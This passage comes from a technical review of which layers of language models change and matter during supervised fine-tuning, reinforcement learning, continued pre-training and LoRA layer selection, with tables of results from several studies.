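|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
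| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | not tested |
| Mamba-130m | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Mamba-370m | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.35 |
| Mamba-790m | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
| Mamba-2.8B | +0.28 | +0.29 | not tested |

The correlation was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest updates were typically in layers 28 to 35 of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and in layers 24 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Layer 0 alone accounted for more than half of the total necessity in both models. The other necessary layers were more scattered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the six most necessary layers were typically 0, 1, 2, 7, 14 and 31, so the last layer was both necessary and plastic.

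The pattern is clear in the three smaller Llama models and in Qwen3-1.7B, but the correlation of −0.06 for Qwen3-14B is practically zero. If the two rankings of 40 layers were unrelated, a single correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.16. Averaging over ten tasks reduces this noise less than averaging ten independent correlations would, because different tasks produce similar rankings.

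In the two largest transformers, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero. Abbes and colleagues explain this by a second group of plastic layers near the input. That explanation fits Qwen3-32B, whose largest updates were in layers 4 to 6 and 60 to 63, but it fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because for most tasks its largest updates were in the last 16 of its 80 layers. Abbes and colleagues don't extend the negative result to models above 14 billion parameters and have no evidence about models above 70 billion.

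### Three checks on the result

The negative correlation does not come from layer 0 alone, although that layer is extremely necessary and changes little during fine-tuning. A rank correlation limits the influence of any one layer. Leaving out layer 0 changes the correlation from −0.7 to −0.4 in the invented example, but it changed the average only from −0.39 to −0.35 in the real transformers of up to 14 billion parameters.

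Abbes and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of 13 models to check whether LoRA puts its updates in unusual places. The correlation kept its sign in every model. LoRA and full fine-tuning ranked the layers of Qwen3-0.6B almost identically (a correlation of 0.96) but agreed much less in Qwen3-14B (0.39). The conclusion also held when the researchers divided each update by the size of the layer's original weights, in case layers with larger weights change more. They did not fully fine-tune the two largest transformers, so the near-zero results come only from LoRA.

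The negative correlation held up less well in the third check. LoRA had changed only selected matrices, whereas a bypass removes the whole layer, so the researchers compared attention updates with the removal of attention alone, and feed-forward updates with the removal of the feed-forward network alone. The correlations were still negative in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.58 for attention and −0.27 for feed-forward), but in Qwen3-8B they were −0.07 and +0.15. The negative correlation in Qwen3-8B may therefore depend on comparing updates to part of a layer with the removal of the whole layer.

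### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba keep the same kind of running summary as Falcon-H1 but have no attention. In all four Mamba models in the table, the more necessary layers tended to change more. RWKV6-3B, which also processes text recurrently, had the highest correlation, +0.54. Size can't explain the contrast with transformers, because Llama-3.2-3B and Mamba-2.8B are about the same size and their correlations are −0.48 and +0.28.

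A correlation of about 0.25 is weak, so the top layers in the two rankings can still differ. In Mamba-790m, the most necessary layers were typically 0, 1, 34, 46 and 47, while the most plastic were 2, 20, 38, 40 and 41. Falcon-Mamba-7B is an exception to the pattern of positive correlations in state-space models, with a correlation of −0.02.

Zamba2-2.7B combines both designs, with 45 Mamba layers and nine layers that include attention. Its overall correlation was +0.05. The nine attention layers make up 17 per cent of the layers but received 36 per cent of the LoRA updates and accounted for only 10 per cent of the necessity. Abbes and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of layer behave differently even within one model, but caution that the evidence comes from one model with a single ratio of attention to Mamba layers.

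### Plastic layers and forgetting

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can make it worse at an earlier one. If both tasks mainly change the same late layers, the second task might overwrite what the first one taught. To test this, Abbes and colleagues trained each model on task A and then on task B, using LoRA in only six layers. These were either the most plastic layers for task A or the least plastic. They measured forgetting as

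perplexity on task A after training on B / perplexity on task A before training on B

A value of 1 means no forgetting. In the transformers, training the most plastic layers gave an average of 3.24, and training the least plastic gave 2.33, a significant difference (p < 0.001, 66 pairs of runs). In the state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.45, 54 pairs).

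The least plastic layers might forget less only because they learned less. They did learn task A less well, with an average perplexity of 2.00 before task B, compared with 1.71 for the most plastic layers (lower is better). Multiplying these averages by the forgetting ratios gives a rough estimate of the final perplexity on task A, about 4.7 for the least plastic layers and 5.5 for the most plastic. By this estimate, the least plastic layers ended up better at task A even though they had learned it less well.

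This did not hold in every model. The same calculation gives 5.1 for the most plastic layers and 5.3 for the least plastic in Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.0 and 4.4 in Qwen3-4B. In those two models, training the most plastic layers produced a higher forgetting ratio but probably left the model no worse at task A. The average also depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, where the ratios were 6.83 and 2.67. The averages for the state-space models combine opposite results. Training the most plastic layers caused more forgetting than training the least plastic in Mamba-370m (2.93 against 1.48), but less in Mamba-2.8B (2.68 against 3.45).

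Abbes and colleagues present this experiment as a test of a mechanism, not a guide to training on many tasks. They note that longer task sequences, longer training or a different LoRA size could change the results, and even reverse their order.

### Other studies of supervised fine-tuning

An earlier paper, *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reported that fine-tuning with LoRA treats layers unequally, with large weight norms at the bottom and top of the model and small ones everywhere in between. Based on this, the paper proposed a training method that always updates the bottom and top layers and picks a few of the others at random. Each of the other layers has a probability of γ/N of being trained at any time, where N is the number of layers and γ is the average number of these layers active at once. With 32 layers and γ = 2, a middle layer is trained a sixteenth of the time.

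Using fixed probabilities assumes that the pattern is the same for every task and throughout training. *GRASS* (2026) criticises this assumption and updates the probabilities during training according to the size of each layer's gradient. In the small model TinyLlama, these sizes varied between datasets. Abbes and colleagues also found exceptions to the usual order. In Qwen3-8B, for instance, the layer that changed most was 33, 34 or 35 for eight of the ten tasks, but layer 24 for questions about long documents.

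*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models' developers had tuned all the weights, using much more data than a laboratory experiment does. The attention weights again changed most in the top layers. The comparison left out the feed-forward networks, which hold most of a layer's weights.

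The residual streams of each model's two versions also differed more towards the output. In OLMo2-32B, the average distance between them stayed below 1 through most of the layers and rose above 12 in the last five. These distances are weaker evidence about the late layers than the weight changes are, because the stream after layer 60 includes the effects of changes to all earlier layers. That stream also has a much larger norm than the stream after layer 5, so the same relative difference would produce a greater distance.

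It may be possible to predict which layers fine-tuning will affect most. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues looked for layers where a pre-trained model sharply rearranges its internal vectors, and found that fine-tuning affected these same layers most.

### Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage of training, including methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, such as DPO. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent were unchanged after more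 than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers. Only the normalisation weights stayed almost unchanged. The changes were also nearly full-rank, so the product of two thin matrices that LoRA uses could not represent them exactly.

"Unchanged" here means a difference of at most 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Some weights that appear unchanged may therefore have received adjustments that were lost in rounding, so the more cautious reading is that reinforcement learning makes many very small changes, rather than that it selects a small part of the network and ignores the rest. Still, when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with the unchanged weights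 frozen, the resulting model was almost identical to the original trained model and did at least as well on every test.

The share of weights that change seems to depend mainly on the training data rather than on reinforcement learning as such. A model that learns from answers it would probably have written anyway needs little adjustment. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written, 91 per cent of the weights stayed the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

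### Where reinforcement learning has its effect

Two layers can have the same share of changed weights and still change by different amounts. If a fifth of the weights change in each layer, but by ten times as much in one of them, that layer's update has ten times the norm. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, measured these norms in three families of models that answer questions about images. Both supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed it produced the largest updates in the middle layers. In the middle and late layers, the updates from reinforcement learning were concentrated in fewer directions. This is compatible with the updates having nearly full rank, because a matrix can have full rank even if a few directions account for most of its size.

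Li and colleagues then built hybrid models that combined layers from before and after reinforcement learning. Taking the middle and late thirds from the reinforcement-trained version improved reasoning on text problems by 1 to 4 points in all three families. They conclude that reinforcement learning works through these layers. But in one family, taking only the early third from that version improved reasoning by 19 points, far more than any combination that kept the original early layers.

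The reinforcement learning was also repeated with one third of the layers frozen. The second score in the table is the share of problems a model solves both when given the image and when given a written description of it.

| Version | Reasoning on text | Image and description |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 | 21 |
| All layers trained | 34 | 29 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 |
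| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 |
| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 |

With the late layers frozen, the model gained as much in reasoning as it did with all layers trained, and it gained six points instead of eight on the other score. These figures contradict the paper's claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvement. Freezing the middle layers, where the updates were largest, did not reduce either score. Training any two thirds of the layers seems to be enough for these gains.

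Other studies look at the effect on the residual stream instead of the weights. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copied the internal state of a preference-tuned Llama 3.2 model into its base version, one layer at a time. Copying it at a few middle layers made the base model behave more like the tuned one. But the state at a middle layer also depends on changes to all earlier layers, so this experiment can't show which layers' weights produced the behaviour. It also used only one pair of models and part of one dataset.

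Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found that the layers whose internal vectors change most are not necessarily the ones where the model settles on its answer. They used reinforcement learning to teach small models to play noughts and crosses. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, training mainly rearranged the vectors around layer 12. Boards from the early, middle and late stages of a game became much easier to tell apart along the main axis of a map of these vectors. But a simple classifier could already identify the stage perfectly before training, so training made this information more prominent but didn't add to it.

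An experiment on 100 pairs of boards with different best moves tested where the model chose its move. While the model processed one board, its residual stream at the answer position was replaced with the stream from the other. Doing this at layer 25 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement and 12 when the stream came from an unrelated board. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The middle layers may still contribute by processing the board at earlier tokens, from which attention could later bring the result to the answer position.

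### Why a large update need not be useful

The size of an update depends on how easily the loss lets a layer move, as well as on how much the movement helps. Suppose that changing a layer by an amount x changes the loss by

−gx + ½hx²

where g is how steeply the loss falls at first and h is how sharply it curves. The loss is lowest at x = g/h, where it has fallen by g²/(2h). If g = 10 and h = 10, the layer moves by 1 and the loss falls by 5. If g = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the layer moves by 10 but the loss falls by only 0.5. The second layer has ten times the plasticity and contributes a tenth of the improvement.

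Abbes and colleagues found signs of this in real transformers. They estimated each layer's curvature from its average squared gradient, and layers with higher estimates tended to be more necessary and to receive smaller updates. They call this estimate coarse and use it only as supporting evidence. Their more formal argument assumes that late layers have the strongest usable gradients relative to their curvature, so it does not explain why late layers change most.

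A lower training loss may not improve the abilities that matter. Zhao and colleagues got better results on GSM8K from training only the middle layers than from training every layer, although the last layers change most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compared many fine-tuned models and found that how much a layer changed best predicted the gain in accuracy for layers at about 60 per cent of the model's depth. This is only a correlation, and good training data could cause both the change in those layers and the gain.

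A more direct way to find the useful changes is to cancel some of them. In *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024) did this with models trained to follow instructions and human preferences. They multiplied each layer's change by 1 to keep it or 0 to cancel it, and learned which layers' changes the model needed. The layers selected for quite different training sets overlapped by nearly 90 per cent. This overlap is less surprising if the method selects many layers, since two random choices of 24 layers out of 32 would overlap by 75 per cent on average. Freezing the rejected layers improved the models overall, so some of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes are harmful.

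## What happens when only some layers are trained

To test whether training particular layers helps, researchers freeze most of the model, train only the remaining layers, and compare the result with a copy in which they trained every layer on the same data. The frozen layers still process every token, but their weights stay the same. This test is more direct than measuring how much each layer changes during fine-tuning, because the size of a change does not show whether it helped.

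Full training may not rely on a particular layer even if training that layer alone produces a gain. When the other layers are frozen, the trained layer has to make the whole adjustment, including changes that full training would have made in other layers.

### Words, facts and rules

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B five kinds of lesson. They invented 25 items of each kind so that the model could not already know them.

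| Lesson | Example of an item | Control case, where the item does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "Daxel" means bird | Is a daxel a chair? |
| Fact | Norvessa's capital is Lumo | Is Norvessa's capital Merin? |
| Rule of behaviour | If an email has no recipient, ask for one | The request names a recipient |
| Cause and effect | Opening valve A lowers the temperature | Valve A is blocked |
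| Procedure | A device is ready after setup, activation and verification | Verification is missing |

LoRA was trained either in all 32 layers or in only eight adjacent layers near the input, in the middle or near the output. Each item had eight or ten training examples, about the fewest needed for training all layers to come close to its best result.

Three measures describe what the model learned. Acquisition is accuracy on new questions that ask about the item directly, half of them paraphrased. Transfer is accuracy on questions that use the item in a new way, such as in a sentence about a daxel building a nest. Boundedness is accuracy on the control cases. The table gives them in that order, as percentages averaged over three training runs.

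| Lesson | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 99.7 / 84.9 / 39.7 | 97.2 / 40.6 / 68.0 | 86.4 / 50.7 / 44.2 | 76.3 / 55.0 / 33.7 |
| Fact | 89.6 / 82.0 / 33.3 | 32.4 / 20.4 / 37.6 | 38.0 / 35.3 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 63.1 / 57.1 |
| Rule of behaviour | 94.0 / 94.2 / 89.6 | 84.1 / 88.2 / 73.1 | 88.0 / 90.4 / 85.8 | 93.1 / 87.6 / 64.2 |
| Cause and effect | 100.0 / 80.2 / 50.0 | 93.5 / 55.1 / 28.4 | 98.5 / 68.0 / 50.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 / 44.7 |
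| Procedure | 82.7 / 68.7 / 75.1 | 74.9 / 33.8 / 44.0 | 75.6 / 62.4 / 76.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 / 82.0 |

Training only the early layers taught the model almost as many word meanings as training all the layers, while training only the late layers taught it about three quarters. The pattern was reversed for facts, where training the late layers worked best and training the early layers worked worst, but training any group of eight layers taught the model far fewer facts than training all the layers.

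The advantage of late layers for learning facts is a little surprising, because an earlier editing method, ROME, inserts single facts by changing the feed-forward network of a middle layer. But ROME calculates its change directly, while LoRA learns its change by gradient descent. Middle layers may therefore be able to hold a new fact even if ordinary training does not easily put it there.

When only the late layers were trained on rules of behaviour, the model learned which action to take (93.1 per cent acquisition) but often took it when it should not have. Training only the middle layers gave slightly lower acquisition but much better boundedness, meaning that the model withheld the action when it should (85.8 per cent, against 64.2 per cent for the late layers). Ramnauth and Scassellati infer that learning an action and learning when to withhold it depend partly on different layers.

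A high boundedness score can be misleading, because a model that has learned nothing can also score very well. Before training, Llama answered 99 per cent of the control questions about facts correctly. Training only the late layers scored higher on that measure than full training (57.1 against 33.3 per cent), but part of this lead may reflect the model having learned fewer facts. Training the late layers also scored highest on incomplete procedures, partly because it made the model cautious. After this training, the model called 8.3 per cent of completed procedures incomplete, compared with 3.2 per cent after training the middle layers.

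### More layers or more parameters

Training all 32 layers adjusts four times as many parameters as training eight, which could explain why it usually did better. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls that equalised the parameter counts by changing the rank of LoRA, the number of columns in its matrix B. One raised the rank from 8 to 32 in the eight layers, and the other lowered it from 8 to 2 when training all layers.

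Changing the rank made little difference to how well the model learned facts. Acquisition was 87.2 per cent with rank 2 in all layers, nearly the same as with rank 8. It was 50.1 per cent with rank 32 in the eight late layers, no better than before. For facts, a small change spread over the whole model worked far better than one of the same capacity confined to a quarter of the layers.

The controls also show how much the results vary by chance. One apparently repeated the original setting for the early layers, with rank 8 in eight layers. Acquisition of word meanings was almost unchanged (97.2 and then 97.5 per cent), but transfer rose from 40.6 to 64.2 per cent and boundedness fell from 68.0 to 46.4 per cent. For procedures, boundedness fell from 44.0 to 11.1 per cent. The acquisition results therefore look reliable, but a difference of 20 points in transfer or boundedness may disappear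 in another three runs.

### Five models compared

The same experiment on four more models tested whether the patterns are specific to Llama. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of the depth that did better in Llama.

| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: early over late, acquisition | 20.8 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 12.9 | −47.7 |
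| Facts: late over early, transfer | 48.7 | 39.8 | 63.3 | 7.8 | 37.8 |
| Rules: middle over late, boundedness | 23.3 | 25.1 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| Causes: middle over early, transfer | 2.7 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Procedures: middle over early, transfer | 19.1 | 24.2 | 32.4 | 1.3 | 21.8 |

Three of the five comparisons had the same sign in every model, which would happen by chance once in 32 times for each. Ramnauth and Scassellati count the result for word meanings as replicated in four of the five models. The exception is Qwen, where late layers were much better for teaching a new word. That difference is larger than the opposite difference in any of the other four models, and the average advantage over all five is only 1.8 points.

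Ramnauth and Scassellati then estimated how much of the variation depends on the lesson and on the model. They described each run by nine numbers, the three measures at the three depths, each relative to full training. Over 75 runs, the kind of lesson accounted for 25.0 per cent of the variation and the model for 34.2 per cent. Randomly assigned labels would account for about 5 per cent for either factor. The remaining 40.8 per cent includes chance and cases in which a lesson suits different depths in different models.

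The lesson therefore matters, but the model matters at least as much. The model's share is probably somewhat overstated, because all five models received the number of training examples that suited Llama. For example, under full training, raising the number of examples per item from ten to 24 increased Gemma's acquisition of the causal rules from 51.2 to 92.7 per cent and its transfer from 16.0 to 57.3 per cent.

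### Reinforcement learning in a single layer

Teaching a model new facts required training many layers, but one layer may be enough for reinforcement learning. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang and colleagues trained one layer at a time and measured its "layer contribution", the share of full training's gain that it recovered. They tested seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models on mathematics, programming and decision-making as an agent, using three related algorithms (GRPO, GiGPO and Dr. GRPO). Training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training, and in some cases exceeded it. The best layers were in the middle of the model, and those near the input and output contributed much less.

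A layer's contribution is the gain from training it alone divided by the gain from full training, so individual values can be unreliable. If full training gains only 4 points, an error of 1 point in the single-layer score shifts the contribution by 0.25. With dozens of layers tested, one may also beat full training by luck. The best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' result is that layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, algorithms and both model families, because luck would not keep putting the same layers at the top.

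### Better reasoning or better formatting

A layer can have a high contribution even if training it does not make the model better at mathematics. Automatic checkers often accept an answer only in a particular form, so a model can raise its score just by learning that form. Suppose that full training raises a score from 40 to 60 per cent, and that 15 of those 20 points come from learning the form. If training one layer taught the model only the form, the score would rise to 55 per cent and the layer would have a contribution of 0.75.

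Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that short training mostly changed how the model formatted its answers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics, then scored its answers both strictly, requiring the right answer inside the expected tags, and leniently, ignoring the tags. Training raised strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent and the share of answers with tags from 9.2 to 53.3 per cent. Lenient accuracy changed much less.

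To see how the model had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector of the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They trained one autoencoder per layer on vectors from before, during and after reinforcement learning, so that each direction kept the same meaning throughout. The directions that training strengthened were mostly active at line breaks, formula delimiters, arithmetic operators and the beginnings of new steps. Training weakened directions for the objects and units in a problem.

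Adding the strengthened directions to the untrained model's stream at layer 27, near the output, raised strict accuracy to 19.2 per cent, slightly more than reinforcement learning achieved. According to the abstract, this method recovers about 80 per cent of the gain. Random directions had no comparable effect.

Another reinforcement learning experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and raised its score on MATH500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Correcting the format accounted for all but 8.6 points of that 37.6-point gain, or about 77 per cent of it.

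When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which formatting cannot explain. But longer training may mainly make the model more reliable at things it could already do. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they took 29 problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning. The model without this training solved an average of 23.5 per cent of them in a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts.

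This only partly weakens the case for the middle layers. It helps explain why training one layer is enough, because the model only has to become more likely to produce solutions it can already produce, and reinforcement learning changes most weights very little anyway. But formatting alone does not explain why the middle layers are the best ones to train. Adding a few directions near the output was enough to fix the format, so a late layer should in principle be able to learn the same correction, but Zhang and colleagues found that late layers contributed much less.

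Du and colleagues saw the largest changes in the stream at late layers. The biggest shift in any direction grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. This is consistent with a high contribution from the middle layers, because whatever a middle layer learns to add remains in the stream, and later layers can amplify it.

The other doubt, that the middle layers may be less special in other models, is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and the two studies of formatting also used Qwen. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, Qwen was the model that reversed the pattern for word meanings. When Li and colleagues froze the middle third of a visual model during reinforcement learning, it lost none of the gain, although the other two thirds of its layers could still learn.

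### Training without backpropagation

Backpropagation needs a lot of memory, because it stores intermediate results on the way to the output and uses them on the way back. Zeroth-order methods avoid this by never calculating a gradient. They shift all the trainable weights w a little in a random direction z, then shift them the opposite way, and compare the two losses:

g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / (2ε)

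w ← w − ηgz

where ε is a small number and η sets the size of the step. If the loss was higher after the first shift, g is positive and the weights move the other way.

*Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single early layer dominates this kind of fine-tuning. Training only that layer matched or beat training the whole model on average across nine benchmarks in Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, and it was up to 4.52 times faster. Each model had the same dominant layer for every task, though the layer differed between models. It was always the first layer with activation outliers, which are activation values far larger than the rest, so a developer can find it before training by running some text through the model.

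Yu and colleagues' explanation is that the dominant layer is very sensitive to small shifts in its weights and sits early in the model, so the effects of a shift can build up in all the layers that follow. If each of those layers enlarged a disturbance by 5 per cent, the disturbance would be about four times as large after 29 layers.

A strong effect on the loss matters more here than in ordinary training, because each step measures only one number for all the weights together. Take two weights, and suppose that the loss changes by 10 per unit of the first and by 0.1 per unit of the second. If z shifts each weight by +1 or −1 at random, then

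g = 10z₁ + 0.1z₂

The first weight moves in proportion to gz₁, which is 10.1 or 9.9, so every step is close to its true slope of 10. The second moves in proportion to gz₂, which is 10.1 or −9.9. Its true slope is only 0.1, far smaller than the noise from the first weight, so it moves mostly at random. Freezing it removes this random movement and does little harm. Backpropagation would have given both weights their exact slopes, so the dominance of one layer under zeroth-order training is no reason to expect the same layer to dominate under other training methods.

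### Continued pre-training

Developers sometimes adapt a model to a new language or field by continuing its pre-training on plain text. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B and about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. They trained three versions, one with all 28 layers trained, one with only the 14 nearest the input, and one with only the 14 nearest the output. They then tested each version on two Chinese exams with four options per question. The table gives accuracy under likelihood scoring, and generation scoring gave nearly the same figures.

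| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Deep half | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Shallow half | 29.6% | 28.4% |

Training the shallow half did best on both exams, but it scored only slightly above the 25 per cent that random guessing gives, and the other two versions scored close to that level. Wu and colleagues do not give the model's scores before the extra training. If it had scored well above 30 per cent, all three runs damaged it, and the result shows only that training the shallow half did the least damage.

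The sample outputs make damage seem likely. In an example of a good response, the model whose shallow half was trained continued a sentence about New York by calling it the capital of the United States. Wu and colleagues report a spread of zero over five repeated evaluations, but they used a deterministic test on the same trained model each time, so this doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

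They froze the deep half because of a measurement on the intact model. They applied the output head to the residual stream after each layer and found that the probability of the model's final answer changed most in the deep layers, which they call execution zones. This shows where the answer becomes readable, but not that training those layers would destroy the model's ability to produce it.

### Choosing layers for LoRA

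Most developers who fine-tune with LoRA apply it to every layer. Skipping some layers saves memory and time, so several groups have looked for a way to choose which ones to skip.

In *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) trained only the half of the layers that changed the residual stream most. They measured the change with centred kernel alignment, which measures how far examples that are similar to one another before a layer remain similar after it. Unlike cosine similarity, it is unaffected by a rotation applied to all examples. The table averages their scores on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP).

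| Model | LoRA in all layers | Half chosen by similarity | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6 | 28.3 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

Training half the layers seems to be enough, and in two models it gave better results than training all of them. But Ogawa and colleagues took the scores for all layers from another paper and ran only the experiments for the other two columns themselves, so small differences in set-up could account for the gains. Comparing their own two columns is more reliable, and there the choice of layers made little difference. Training the middle half was slightly worse in Llama-2, slightly better in Gemma, and clearly worse in Mistral only on one programming test.

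Smaller models gave similar results. In the 12-layer RoBERTa, choosing layers by the similarity method beat five simple rules on GLUE, with margins from 0.2 points (over choosing the middle layers) to 2.5 points (over choosing the first layers). Doubling the rank in the six chosen layers raised the average score by only 0.09 points, which agrees with the finding for facts in Llama that extra capacity in the same layers barely helps.

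Zhao and colleagues also recommend training the middle layers, and update only those between 20 and 80 per cent of a model's depth. Their largest reported gain over standard LoRA is 10.2 per cent, so the typical gain must be smaller.

### Do different tasks need different layers?

If the best layers to train depend on the task, no fixed rule for choosing them can be right for every use. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, tested for this dependence on the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained LoRA on four sets of instructions (Chinese, English, programming and mixed requests), disabled one sublayer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. For each set, they listed the seven layers with the largest effects.

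The average overlap between two lists was 39.5 per cent by the Jaccard index, which is the number of layers on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of seven that share four layers have an index of 4/10, or 40 per cent, so two tasks typically had about four of their seven layers in common. Two lists of seven picked at random from 24 layers would share about two on average.

Layers 0, 1 and 2 were on all four lists. Each list had four other layers, and a pair of lists shared only about one of these. Two random sets of four from the remaining 21 layers would share 4 × 4/21, or about 0.8, on average, so beyond the first three layers the lists overlap hardly more than they would by chance.

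Some of this disagreement must be measurement noise. Zuo and colleagues repeated the selection for the same task in four other models, using new samples of text, and the Jaccard index was between 0.65 and 0.75. This means that two lists for the same task shared about 79 to 86 per cent of their layers, compared with 57 per cent for two different tasks. The gap suggests that the task matters, though less than the figure of 39.5 per cent first seems to imply.

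It is less clear that these are the layers where LoRA had its effect. Disabling a sublayer removes its original function along with anything fine-tuning added. Feed-forward networks accounted for 58.4 per cent of the measured effect, although LoRA had changed only attention. Scores from the untrained model also correlated fairly well with those from trained models (0.63 to 0.89). The score is therefore close to a measure of how necessary each sublayer is to the model, and layers 0 to 2 appear on every list, as the bypass experiments would lead us to expect.

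Zuo and colleagues used scores from the model before fine-tuning to choose which layers to train with LoRA. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, training 8 of the 28 layers gave an average score of 59.1 per cent on eight common-sense tests, against 56.9 per cent for training all layers. The advantage disappeared in larger models. Both methods averaged 82.5 per cent in Qwen3-8B, and in Qwen3-32B training only some layers gave 87.1 per cent, against 87.3 for all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 1.9 points higher than with all layers trained, but five of the eight scores were lower, and a 13-point gain on PIQA accounted for most of the increase.

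Training only some layers looks less favourable when measured by perplexity. In a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions, applying LoRA to the 12 highest-ranked layers gave a perplexity of about 12.3. That was much better than the 16.4 from 12 random layers, but worse than the 5.75 from all 36. A benchmark score can thus stay level while the model fits its training material much less closely, just as removing layers can leave multiple-choice accuracy intact but harm next-token prediction.

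### Training fewer layers to forget less

Leaving layers frozen may also protect what a model already knows. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, applied LoRA only to layers with a cosine score above 0.15, measured at the last token of 100 prompts. They trained four models on mathematics, then tested them on mathematics and on three common-sense tests unrelated to the training. Each cell gives the average score for mathematics, then for common sense.

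| Model | Before training | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

Training only the selected layers improved mathematics as much as training the whole model, and common-sense scores fell much less. In Llama-3.2-1B, training the same number of randomly chosen layers gave 51.4 per cent in mathematics but only 27.1 per cent in common sense, so most of the protection came from the choice of layers rather than from training fewer of them.

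Part of what the models forgot may have been how to answer in the expected form. Before training, Llama-3-8B scored 32.0 per cent on the common-sense tests, not far above the roughly 28 per cent expected from guessing, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.1. After fine-tuning on computer programs, Llama-3-8B scored 61.7 with LoRA in all layers and 67.4 with LoRA in the selected ones. Training on programs is unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, so it probably knew many of the answers already but did not give them in a form that was marked correct. Selecting layers may preserve the ability to answer in the expected form as much as it preserves knowledge.

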